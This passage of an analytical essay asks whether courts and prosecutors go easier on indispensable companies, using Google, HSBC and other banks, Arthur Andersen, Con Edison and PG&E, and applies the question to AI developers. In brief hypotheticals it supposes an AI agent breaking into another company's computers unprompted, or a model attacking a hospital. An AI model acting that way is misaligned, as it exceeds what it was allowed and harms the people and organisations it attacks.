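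In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. He held that Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints, and he thought a sale would be messy and risky. He let the payments continue because ending them could seriously harm, and in some cases cripple, the companies that received them. Mozilla's finance chief had testified that losing Google's money could put Firefox out of business. Mehta did ban exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Alphabet's shares rose about 9% the next day, adding more than $200 billion to its value.

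The two opinions are compatible. Meta's lawyers made a general prediction about an industry with plenty of money, while Mehta had testimony from a specific business that would be harmed. A developer that wants to avoid a shutdown would do better to call customers such as hospitals and banks as witnesses than to warn about the future of AI. Plaintiffs can prepare by showing how quickly those customers could switch to another model.

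Mehta's ruling also fits the expectation that leniency comes late, since the finding that Google broke the law stood and he held back only on the remedy. He did so even though Google was in no danger of failing. If concern for Firefox could influence the remedy against a company as rich as Google, concern for OpenAI's customers would surely influence a remedy against OpenAI.

These rulings support only modest conclusions because they are few, nearly all come from single trial judges in northern California, and several are provisional. Plaintiffs have won orders that cost developers little and lost those that would have cost them more, but the more expensive requests also had weaker legal support, so judges' reluctance to hurt a developer may have played little part.

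The reasons for the Florida ruling will matter more than the result. If the judge finds that the state will probably win but still refuses to stop development because of the harm to OpenAI's customers or investors, that would be direct evidence of an enforcement ceiling. A refusal because the guardrails are too vague, or because consumer law does not cover training, would not show whether such a ceiling exists.

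## Banks: prosecutions softened for fear of collapse

Unlike a judge who refuses to stop a company, a prosecutor who decides not to charge one usually doesn't have to explain why, so outsiders can seldom tell whether fear of a collapse played a part. The big banks are the best-documented exception, because a US attorney general spoke openly about that fear in 2013 and congressional staff later obtained some of the officials' emails.

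### Who decides, and what a conviction sets off

Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges against a company, and neither victims nor judges can force it to. A company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job if the employee meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. Large companies often meet that test, so whether they are charged depends largely on prosecutors' discretion.

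The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* lists 11 factors for prosecutors to weigh, including "collateral consequences", the harm a prosecution would do to the public and to blameless people such as employees and pension holders. Judges, by contrast, normally keep civil juries from hearing about such harm.

Prosecutors can also choose a middle course. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them after a few years if the company pays and reforms. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors file no charges.

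A criminal fine seldom ruins a large company, but a conviction can lead other agencies to take away its right to do business. A national bank, for example, needs a federal charter. Under the banking law in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), after a bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, must announce an intention to end its charter and must schedule a hearing. The Comptroller considers, among other things, how much senior executives knew about the laundering. The hearing is optional after a conviction under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for money laundering.

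A conviction can also stop a bank from running mutual funds or managing pension money, and federal agencies may refuse to buy from it. Officials can waive nearly all of these restrictions or decide not to impose them, so whether a conviction closes a bank depends mostly on what other parts of the government do next.

### Arthur Andersen

The fear of convicting companies goes back to Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, writes that the firm and the Justice Department tried to negotiate a plea. When the talks broke down, prosecutors charged Andersen with one count of obstruction of justice.

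The charge against Arthur Andersen became public in March 2002, and a jury convicted the firm in June. By August it had closed in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Has the Pendulum Swung Too Far?* About 28,000 people had worked there. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, too late to save the firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

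The prosecution was probably not the only cause of Andersen's collapse. Delta and Merck had dropped the firm before the indictment, and its audits of other companies had already ended in scandal. Still, a convicted firm could not continue auditing public companies, which was Andersen's main business.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how defense lawyers used the Andersen story to tell prosecutors that charging a company puts thousands of innocent people out of work. In 2003 the Justice Department endorsed deferred prosecution for companies. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, Claypool's 2019 report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts fewer than five deferred and non-prosecution agreements a year before 2003 and more than 40 in both 2007 and 2010. The number of companies convicted in federal court fell from 296 in 2000 to 99 in 2018.

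### HSBC

HSBC, based in London, is one of the world's largest banks. From 2006 to 2010 its American arm had too few staff checking for money laundering and put Mexico in its lowest risk category. It failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank, and drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American arm.

Other parts of the group had spent years disguising payments from countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan. Staff deleted names from payment messages or added notes like "do not mention our name in NY". About $660 million in banned transactions went through US banks.

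*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, relies on Treasury emails and gives the fullest account of how prosecutors responded to the fear of a bank's collapse. In early September 2012, Jennifer Shasky, who ran the Justice Department's money-laundering section, told other agencies on a call that the department was considering her section's recommendation to ask HSBC to plead guilty. This alarmed the officials on the call from the Financial Services Authority, Britain's bank regulator.

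On September 10 George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread trouble to others. On a call the next day, the Comptroller's staff said they could not rule out a hearing on HSBC's charter. The British regulators said that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a "global financial disaster".

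Shasky told the others that senior officials were still "very strongly considering" a prosecution but wanted to understand the consequences better. The prosecutors then stopped joining the weekly calls. On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder attended a meeting with HSBC's executives, and the Justice Department offered a take-it-or-leave-it deferred prosecution agreement.

HSBC negotiated for another month and won weaker terms. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. Under the final version, a failing score "could" cost the whole bonus, and only for senior executives.

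The parties announced the deal on December 11, 2012. HSBC admitted the facts, forfeited $1.256 billion, paid $665 million in civil penalties and accepted an independent monitor for five years. Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, said in *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks at HSBC Press Conference* that the bank had replaced virtually all of its senior management. The $1.92 billion total was a record, but one analyst put it at about five weeks of HSBC's income, and the bank's shares rose on the day of the announcement.

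In March 2013 Holder told a Senate committee that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a charge might hurt the national or even the world economy. After an outcry, he told a House committee in May that his words had been misconstrued and that "banks are not too big to jail".

### How much the HSBC case proves

The House staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled their own specialists for fear of the consequences, and that Holder had misled Congress. These conclusions call for some caution because the staff were Republicans investigating a Democratic administration in an election year, and the committee never adopted their report. The Justice Department also refused to hand over its own records, so the emails show what prosecutors told other agencies but not what Holder and his advisers said to one another.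 Still, the order of events and Holder's first testimony make it very likely that fear of the consequences influenced the decision.

The fear seems to have rested on little analysis. When the department asked the Treasury what a criminal case would do to the financial system, the Treasury replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment, according to testimony by David Cohen, a Treasury official. The British regulators predicted disaster, but they represented the bank's home country.

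The US government also had partial control over the danger. The plea under discussion was for violating the Bank Secrecy Act. After such a plea, a hearing on revoking the bank's charter is optional, and the Comptroller had good reason to avoid starting a panic. Holder could have asked for a commitment that the bank would keep its charter. The British argued that even uncertainty about the charter could start a run, which is a reason to settle the question before announcing a plea.

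Fear of collapse does not explain why nobody at HSBC faced charges for this conduct, since prosecuting a manager would not have threatened the bank's charter. Prosecutors often struggle to prove what a particular executive in a large organization knew. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who helped create the main registry of corporate prosecutions, found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of their deals with companies from 2001 to 2012. Some of the leniency toward HSBC may therefore have had causes other than fear of its collapse.

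### Companies that survived conviction

Convictions may be less likely to destroy companies than the Andersen story implies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) used Garrett's data to trace publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 companies, 36 were still trading under the same name on the same exchange, 11 had merged or been bought on good terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

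The sample is small. If 6% of convictions destroyed the company, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding no such case among 51. The sample is also not random, because prosecutors were already offering deferred prosecution to companies they thought a conviction might destroy. Andersen was a private partnership, so the sample would have excluded it.

Markoff would keep deferred prosecution for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, as Andersen's threatened its auditing. A bank that could lose its charter seems to fit that description, so his study does not settle whether Holder was wrong about HSBC.

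Later guilty pleas are better evidence about banks. In May 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. Weeks later BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions by moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It agreed to pay $8.9 billion, more than its profit for the previous year. France's president had written to President Obama on the bank's behalf, much as Osborne had written about HSBC, but this time prosecutors insisted on a plea.

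In May 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. None of these banks lost its license or closed because of its plea. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, nearly nine years after its own conviction, when customers withdrew their money following years of losses and scandals.

The banks survived partly because officials had prepared. Prosecutors consulted regulators before the pleas, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Labor Department granted waivers that let convicted banks keep managing funds and pension money. New York's regulator barred parts of BNP from processing some dollar payments for a year but gave the bank six months to get ready. SEC commissioner Kara Stein objected in 2015 that the waivers were making such convictions largely symbolic.

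Her criticism is fair, but unlike HSBC's deal, the pleas put a crime on the record and showed that the government can convict a bank without closing it. They also show roughly how much prosecutors have been willing to collect. BNP's penalty was less than a tenth of its equity, and Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts only six deferred or non-prosecution deals with criminal penalties of $1 billion or more between 2009 and 2020. None of these cases tested whether the government would take so much money that a bank had to close.

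TD Bank's case followed the same pattern. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), it was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay the Justice Department over $1.8 billion. It owed $3.09 billion in total, including penalties from regulators.

Prosecutors charged the bank under the general conspiracy statute, although one object of the conspiracy was money laundering. This protected the bank's charter, because the Comptroller must hold a charter hearing only after a conviction under the money-laundering statutes. The Comptroller's office instead fined the bank $450 million and barred its US retail banks from growing beyond their total assets that September, about $434 billion (OCC, 2024). It could order them to shrink if they were slow to fix their controls.

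### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

The model for that penalty was the Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. In February 2018 the Fed barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its risk management and an outside reviewer checked the work. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the punishment unprecedented. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025.

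Other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 142% over that period, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025). If Wells Fargo had matched the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets by early 2025. Assuming steady growth and a typical bank return of 1% a year on the extra assets, the limit cost it roughly $13 billion in profit, about 70 times the 2016 penalty.

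Customers kept their accounts throughout. The owners bore the cost, which rose with every year that the bank failed to satisfy the Federal Reserve. Unlike a one-time fine, this gave managers a reason to finish the repairs. They still took more than seven years, so the incentive was evidently not overwhelming.

The Federal Reserve did relax the limit once, in April 2020, so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Officials were again lenient because other people needed the bank, but they made only a narrow exception and kept the rest of the penalty in force. Holder's department, by contrast, had considered seeking a guilty plea but never did.

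Wells Fargo also received the leniency that banks usually get. In 2020 it settled a criminal investigation into its fake accounts by paying $3 billion and entering a deferred prosecution agreement.

### Do lenient deals lead to more crime?

If deferred prosecution weakens deterrence, companies that receive it should offend again more often than companies that plead guilty. Claypool found 38 companies that had faced another federal criminal case after a deferred or non-prosecution deal. Half were banks or other financial firms, and 36 had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The Justice Department had made 535 such deals since 1992. It punished companies for breaking the terms only seven times, and it prosecuted only three of those companies.

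This shows that big companies reoffend after lenient deals, but not that the deals cause it. Claypool did not compare these companies with similar ones that had been convicted. A bank with 200,000 employees has more chances to break the law than a small firm, and more investigators watching it. A later case may also concern conduct from before the first deal, as with HSBC's second deferred prosecution agreement, made in 2018 over currency trades from 2010 and 2011.

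Estimates of corporate recidivism vary with what people count. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2022 that 10% to 20% of corporate criminal settlements involved repeat offenders, according to *DOJ’s Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism* (Arnold & Porter, 2022). *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) reports that 13 of 240 companies in foreign bribery cases, about 5%, were repeat offenders. That figure excludes companies that later committed other kinds of crime.

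*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) makes a comparison missing from Claypool's count, between each company's record before and after its first settlement with prosecutors. The study started with 212 settlements that US public companies reached from 2001 to 2018. Companies with deferred or non-prosecution deals became less likely to face another federal prosecution, while those that pleaded guilty showed no such improvement. But the companies with deals went on to commit more violations of federal, state and local regulations.

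The simplest explanation is that deals reduce serious crime, perhaps because they usually require reforms and sometimes a monitor. But prosecutors choose who gets a deal and do not publish all their reasons, so the two groups may have differed from the start, as Shirley acknowledges. Her measure of repeat crime also depends on prosecutors bringing a second case. If they spared a company once because it was too important to convict, they may well spare it again, and its record will look clean. The rise in regulatory violations is harder to explain this way, because other agencies record them. Shirley's sample also excludes foreign companies, so her results do not cover HSBC or BNP.

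Deferred prosecution relies on the threat to prosecute a company that breaks the terms. That threat is weak if prosecutors made the deal because they feared a conviction would cause a collapse, since they will have the same fear when the company breaks the terms, and the company knows this. The Justice Department did carry out such a threat in 2015, when it decided that UBS, the Swiss bank, had broken an earlier non-prosecution agreement and made it plead guilty. But other banks had pleaded guilty over the previous year and survived, so prosecutors had less reason to fear a collapse.

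### From banks to AI developers

Like banks, frontier AI developers have many customers who depend on them, and the government may be one of them. A conviction could lead federal agencies to stop buying from a developer. But as with the banks, officials could decide to keep buying, and an agency that relied on the developer's models would press for that.

An AI developer has no bank charter to lose, so the mechanism that Holder's department feared does not apply. It also holds no deposits that customers could withdraw within hours if they heard it might close. A run on one bank can spread to healthy banks, but users who left ChatGPT would strengthen OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI has also said it does not need a federal backstop, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that a conviction would wreck the economy.

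On the other hand, no regulator can take over a failing AI developer as it could a failing bank, so a prosecutor who misjudged the risk of collapse would have less help. Bank supervisors can also limit a bank's growth, while no agency has a similar standing power to limit, say, the computing capacity an AI developer may use. Prosecutors may therefore find it harder to punish a developer severely without endangering its survival.

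Prosecutors would also need a crime to charge. Federal law makes it an offense for a bank to run a poor anti-money-laundering program, but it has no equivalent for poor safety testing of AI models. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, prosecutors may be unable to show that any employee intended it. They could decline to bring charges for that reason alone, and nobody outside the Justice Department would learn whether fear of a collapse had also influenced the decision.

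In some ways a frontier developer is more like Andersen than HSBC. Its main assets include skilled staff and customers' trust, and a few close rivals could take over most of its work. Andersen's clients found new auditors within months, many of its staff went with them, and the economy did not suffer much. But Andersen's collapse reduced the five big accounting firms to four. In 2005, when prosecutors had evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled for $456 million and a deferred prosecution agreement, reportedly in part because they did not want to reduce the number to three. If a court or a prosecutor closed one frontier developer, the remaining ones would become harder to punish.

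## Utilities: limits on blackout and wildfire liability

A judge can spare a company in a civil suit by holding that it owed the injured person no duty of care, much as a prosecutor can spare one by not charging it. Open Casebook's *Duty*, a chapter for law students, calls this a powerful defense. A defendant can accept, for argument's sake, that it behaved unreasonably and still win, often before anyone has gathered much evidence or chosen a jury. The case then ends before anyone calculates the damages, so the court doesn't find out whether the company could have paid them.

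Water and electricity companies have won some of the leading cases of this kind. Like a dominant AI developer, they can hurt many people with one failure, and those people can't easily do without their services.

### A fire and a water company

The reasoning goes back to a warehouse fire in Rensselaer, New York. The local water company had a contract to supply the city's hydrants for $42.50 a year each. When a building caught fire, the company was promptly told but, according to the complaint, failed to provide enough pressure. The fire spread to the H.R. Moch Company's warehouse, and Moch sued the water company.

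In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), New York's highest court rejected Moch's claim against the water company. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the company had made its promise to the city, not to each resident. If Moch could sue, the company would have to pay for the damage "though the whole city is laid low", and Cardozo did not believe anyone would agree to such a risk for so small a fee.

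Cardozo also asked whether the company had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had only failed to help. He thought low water pressure was a failure to help. He left open whether a company would be liable if it had acted with malice or with reckless indifference to consequences it foresaw.

An AI developer could cite *Moch* in its defense if an outage of its service harmed a hospital patient. The case would help much less if the developer's model had attacked the hospital, because the developer would then have launched the harm itself.

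But Cardozo mentioned another New York rule that would limit a developer's liability for an attack. Someone who carelessly set fire to a building had to pay its owner, but not the owners of other buildings to which the fire spread. If courts applied that rule to a computer worm, the developer would owe money only to the first victim. Cardozo did not say whether he thought the rule was wise, and most states never adopted it.

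### The 1977 blackout

A blackout in New York City on the evening of July 13, 1977, left about three million customers without power. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc.* (1981), two lightning strikes 18 minutes apart had cut lines linking Consolidated Edison, the city's electric utility, to neighboring utilities.

Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued Con Edison for spoiled food and lost business. It said the utility's backup turbines were idle because the technicians had gone home, and that the man running the system that night lacked the experience for the job. Con Edison's rate schedule, which its regulator had approved, protected it from claims over ordinary negligence, so Food Pageant had to prove gross negligence, the failure to use even slight care. The jury found gross negligence, and the Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

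The same court later ruled that Con Edison could not contest its gross negligence again in other blackout cases. The main remaining question was who could sue.

Julius Strauss, 77, lived in an apartment building in Queens. The blackout stopped the electric pump that supplied his water, so on the second day he headed to the basement to get some and fell on the dark stairs. Con Edison supplied power to his apartment under a contract with him, but it supplied power to the stairs under a contract with his landlord.

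The court ruled against the injured tenant by five votes to two. Kaye (1985), in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, accepted that his injury might have been foreseeable and that the lack of a contract did not always rule out a duty. But she wrote that courts must protect defendants from "crushing exposure to liability". If a tenant could sue, so could his guests, people making deliveries, the customers of every darkened shop and the occupants of every office building. She saw no rational limit once liability extended beyond Con Edison's own customers.

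Judge Bernard Meyer dissented, joined by Matthew Jasen, who had also dissented in the *Boomer* cement case. Meyer agreed that judges may consider public policy in deciding whether a duty exists, but he objected that the majority had simply assumed that liability would crush Con Edison. The company could ask its regulator for higher rates or accept lower earnings for its shareholders. Meyer wanted a judge to hear evidence on this before dismissing the suit, with Con Edison having to prove that the danger was great enough to justify the limit. Otherwise, he wrote, the rule was "the more persons injured through a tort-feasor's gross negligence, the less the responsibility".

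Kaye replied that the court was setting a rule for future cases as well as this one, and did not need a hearing to recognize the obvious effects of a citywide blackout. That is a reasonable answer about the number of people affected, but a weak one about the money. In *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund*, for example, a trial court awarded $78,138.27 against Con Edison to Nicholas Longo, a tenant who fell on the stairs of his building on the night of the blackout. An appeals court reversed the award because of *Strauss*. If a thousand people had won as much as Longo, Con Edison would have owed $78 million, but the judges did not know how many such people there were.

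New York judges still apply the rule. In 2015 an appeals court dismissed a claim by a man who fell in a common area of his cooperative apartment building during a power cut (New York Appellate Digest, *Electricity-Supplier (Con Edison) Did Not Owe a Duty of Care*, 2015).

### California's COVID case

California courts, which will hear many AI cases, also limit duties because of the consequences for society. In 2020 Victory Woodworks, a construction contractor, moved workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19 to a site in San Francisco, allegedly without the precautions that a county health order required. Robert Kuciemba caught the virus there and passed it to his wife, Corby, who spent weeks in the hospital, part of that time on a respirator. She sued Victory for negligence.

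The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2023 that employers owe no duty to prevent the spread of COVID-19 to their workers' households. *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc* (Corrigan, 2023) starts from a state statute that imposes a general duty of reasonable care. Judges may make exceptions after considering factors the court set out in 1968, including how foreseeable the harm was, how much blame the defendant deserves, whether insurance is available, and the burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community.

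The court found the harm plainly foreseeable but gave more weight to the burden on the community. Corrigan feared that employers would take precautions that slowed essential services, and that the possible plaintiffs would number "not thousands but millions of Californians" (quoted in ABA Journal's *Employers not liable for spread of COVID-19 to workers' homes*).

*Kuciemba* would help an AI developer more than *Strauss* in one respect, because under it even a defendant that created the danger can avoid a duty if enough people could sue. Con Edison had failed to supply electricity, whereas Victory had allegedly created the danger by moving the workers.

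In another respect, *Kuciemba* makes leniency harder. Corrigan explains that the court has to decide whether to exempt a whole category of conduct, whatever the facts of the case. A judge who wanted to save OpenAI could not rule that OpenAI was too important to owe a duty. The exemption would have to cover something like the release of frontier models, so it would also protect Google and Meta, although both could pay far more.

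In 2016 the same court took a middle course, holding that employers must take care to stop workers from carrying asbestos fibers home, but that they owe this duty only to members of the workers' households. A court could similarly let people sue an AI developer for physical injuries but not for lost profits.

### Is this a proper use of judges' power?

Judges in AI negligence cases could limit developers' duties in the same way, although Ramakrishnan wants them to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional harm.

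There is a good argument that this power is legitimate. Judges made most of negligence law, and somebody has to decide where liability stops. A ruling on duty is public and applies to everyone in the same position, and the legislature can reverse it. Such a ruling is also more honest than trimming awards without admitting why. Liability raises the price of electricity, so residents of a blacked-out city would pay for much of their own compensation. Con Edison also still owed damages to its customers, which gave it some reason to be careful.

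The argument about prices works best for small losses spread over many people, who can bear them or insure against them. But the blackout cases reached the opposite result. The grocery chain could recover the cost of its spoiled food, while Strauss, who was physically injured, got nothing from Con Edison.

The main argument against limiting duty is that it protects the companies whose carelessness could do the most harm. A company that could hurt ten million people may owe no duty to most of them, even though a company that could hurt only ten owes a duty to them all. A no-duty ruling also leaves every victim it covers with nothing, including those the developer could easily have paid, whereas a cap on damages still makes the developer pay up to the cap.

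A developer that owes a duty only to its own customers has less incentive to invest in safety, as the worked example from the section on incentives shows. The developer's model could do $200 billion of damage. Suppose the developer could pay for all of it, but its customers would suffer only 5% of the harm. It then has $10 billion at stake. Under strict liability, that is enough to make it buy the advanced safety regime, which leaves a 0.5% risk of disaster, but not the comprehensive one, which leaves 0.1%. If customers would suffer only 2% of the harm, it buys only the basic regime, which leaves a 1% risk.

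The precautions that a limit on duty discourages may also be easy to take. *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, from the lower appeals court, includes an argument that Con Edison "could have fairly easily prevented the blackout" and that a duty would therefore have required only slight care.

The critics have the better case on AI, mainly because an electric utility accepts obligations in return for its protection. Con Edison had to supply anyone in its territory who applied, and a regulator oversaw its rates. Frontier developers choose their own customers and prices, and Ramakrishnan describes the regulation they face before releasing a model as "anemic". He thinks strong pre-release regulation is urgently needed even if courts impose liability, partly because the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. With regulation this weak, a court that removed liability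 would leave developers with little outside pressure to prevent harm.

Meyer's proposal would address some of the criticism with little downside. Before dismissing a case because liability would ruin the developer, a judge could require the developer to show this with its accounts and insurance policies.

### PG&E before its bankruptcy

California treats spreading fire very differently than New York did in Cardozo's day. If a utility's equipment starts a fire, the utility generally has to pay for the property the fire burns, even if it took reasonable care. Courts developed this rule from the principle that the state must pay for property it takes for public use, reasoning that a utility can spread the cost over all its customers.

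Regulators do not always let a utility pass fire costs on to its customers. In 2017 they refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million in costs from fires in 2007, because it had not managed its lines prudently. A California utility can therefore owe more than it can pay and be unable to avoid liability by arguing that it owed no duty.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves about 16 million people in northern and central California, had a bad safety record before the worst wildfires. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company, imposed penalties of $1.6 billion.

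In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. Prosecutors had planned to seek a fine of up to $562 million but dropped the plan while the jury was deliberating. The judge then imposed the maximum fine, $3 million, and five years of probation. PG&E could have paid the larger fine out of one year's profit, so fear of a collapse probably does not explain the leniency.

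In October 2017, fires across northern California killed 44 people, and state investigators blamed PG&E's equipment for most of the large ones. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower that was nearly a century old and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

Between the two disasters, the state legislature came close to setting an official ceiling on enforcement. A September 2018 law required the commission to determine the most that PG&E could pay for the 2017 fires without harming its customers or its ability to provide safe service. The commission called this amount the "customer harm threshold" and based it mainly on how much the company could borrow while keeping an investment-grade credit rating. Customers would pay any cost above the threshold through charges on their bills, which would repay bonds over many years.

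The threshold limited what PG&E's owners would pay without reducing what victims could claim. This is much better than limiting the utility's duty, because it protects the service without denying victims compensation. It works only because the utility can charge the rest to customers who can't switch providers. An AI developer that raised its prices to cover a disaster would lose customers to its rivals.

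### A judge's $150 billion proposal

Judge William Alsup, who later certified the authors' class action against Anthropic, took over PG&E's probation. In January 2019 he proposed requiring PG&E to inspect its entire grid before the next fire season, remove or trim every tree that could fall on its lines, and cut power in high winds to any line it could not show was safe.

PG&E answered that this would cost between $75 billion and $150 billion, and that it would have to remove more than 100 million trees and raise its rates more than fivefold for a year. The cost would have been at least twice the liability the company then feared from the fires.

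In April Alsup ordered PG&E to obey existing laws on trees near power lines and to carry out its own fire prevention plan, instead of imposing the proposal in its original form. He also barred the company from paying dividends until it complied with those laws. The dividend ban put pressure on shareholders without taking money from repairs or raising customers' bills.

The cost estimate came from PG&E, which wanted to avoid the order, and it reflected an extreme deadline as well as the work itself. The case still shows how hard it is for a judge to design a safety program for a company that millions of people depend on. An order to obey existing law is easier to defend, but it can require only what the law already requires, and no comparable body of detailed safety rules exists for AI models.

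### What the victims received

PG&E filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on January 29, 2019, saying that its wildfire liabilities could exceed $30 billion. It kept supplying electricity while the court worked out who would be paid.

PG&E eventually agreed to pay about $25.5 billion. Local governments and other public bodies received $1 billion. Insurers that had paid policyholders' claims, and investors who had bought some of those claims, received $11 billion in cash. PG&E promised individual victims $13.5 billion through a trust, half in cash and half in its own shares.

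PG&E's first plan, in September 2019, offered the victims at most $8.4 billion. By December, the bankruptcy judge had allowed a jury trial over one of the deadliest 2017 fires, and a group of bondholders had offered a rival plan that would pay victims more. PG&E then raised its offer by $5.1 billion. This is good evidence that a credible threat of a trial and a competing plan can increase what an indispensable company pays.

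The state also weakened the victims' bargaining position. In July 2019 it created a fund to cover future wildfire claims, but PG&E could join only if it resolved its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020. Victims who rejected the deal risked a long fight with a company that might cause another catastrophic wildfire and have no access to the fund.

The shares were a poor form of payment. The trust received about 478 million of them, and each had to be worth a little over $14 to make up the promised $6.75 billion, but they traded at around $9 when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020. The trust waited for the price to recover and sold the last of its shares at the end of 2023. It has paid victims about 70% of the approved value of their claims, and many were paid years after they lost their homes.

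Paying victims in shares also gave them a reason to want PG&E treated gently, since any new penalty would lower the value of their trust. In May 2020 the utilities commission approved penalties of more than $2 billion over the fires, mostly by barring the company from recovering safety costs from its customers. The total included a $200 million fine payable to the state, which the commission permanently suspended, partly to avoid reducing the money available to victims.

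PG&E's shareholders lost a great deal. The shares had traded at around $70 before the 2017 fires. New investors and the victims' trust took about three-quarters of the company, and PG&E paid no common dividend for nearly six years. Still, the old shareholders kept something while victims were not paid in full, which is unusual in a bankruptcy. The prospect of losing most of the company's value should have been enough to deter a manager from spending too little on tree trimming, if the manager had thought such a loss likely.

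### Manslaughter

In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty in a California court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting the Camp Fire. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, said "guilty" to each manslaughter count as the judge read the victims' names. The company paid the maximum fine of about $3.5 million, roughly $42,000 per death, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

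Fear of PG&E's collapse had little to do with the size of the fine, which the legislature had set with human defendants in mind. A person convicted of these crimes would have faced decades in prison, but a company cannot go to prison. PG&E kept its license, as the convicted banks kept theirs, but the utilities commission adopted a six-step process that could end in the loss of the license as a condition of approving the bankruptcy plan. In 2021 the commission put PG&E on the first step for failing to clear trees from its riskiest lines, and it took the company off the next year.

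### The wildfire fund

California's fund for future fires was designed to hold about $21 billion, half from utility shareholders and half from customers through a charge on their bills. It pays claims above $1 billion a year. If the commission later finds that a utility acted unreasonably, the utility has to repay the fund, but its repayments over three years cannot exceed 20% of the shareholders' investment in its power lines. For PG&E that limit is a few billion dollars. The limit does not apply if the utility had no valid safety certificate or showed conscious or willful disregard for safety.

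This law caps what a utility can be made to pay, except for the worst conduct. Victims get paid, and a reckless utility can still lose everything. The weakness is that the cap covers a wide range of conduct between reasonable care and willful disregard, so a utility in that range risks only the capped amount however many homes burn.

In January 2025 the Eaton Fire, which Southern California Edison's equipment may have started, killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Because claims from that one fire could exhaust the fund, the legislature authorized up to $18 billion more for it in September 2025, to be raised by 2045. Customers and shareholders will again each pay half.

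### The Maui settlement

On August 8, 2023, a fire destroyed the town of Lahaina on Maui, Hawaii. It killed 102 people, and one estimate put the cost of rebuilding at $5.5 billion. Investigators traced the fire to broken power lines that Hawaiian Electric had re-energized. The company said its lines had started a fire that morning but that the county fire department had left before it was fully out.

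Hawaiian Electric lost most of its stock market value within weeks, and in August 2024 its parent company warned that it might not be able to stay in business. That same month, Hawaiian Electric joined the state, Maui County, a large landowner and several other defendants in a settlement of about $4 billion. Hawaiian Electric's share is $1.99 billion, mostly in four annual payments, and the state agreed to contribute about $800 million.

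| | PG&E, 2017 and 2018 fires | Maui, 2023 fire |
|---|---|---|
| Total settlement | About $25.5 billion | About $4 billion |
| Utility's share | All of it | About half |
| Bankruptcy | Yes | No |
| Time from last fire to deal with victims | 13 months | 12 months |
| How the utility pays | Cash and shares | Cash in installments |

The Maui settlement protected the utility more gently. Victims did not have to take shares in the company, but the negotiators set the total according to what the defendants could raise. Taxpayers paid part of it, and insurers could not sue the defendants separately after Hawaii's supreme court ruled in 2025 that they could recover only from their policyholders' settlements. No judge had to decide whether to bankrupt the island's only electric company, because the two sides settled before trial.

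### Did the utilities become safer?

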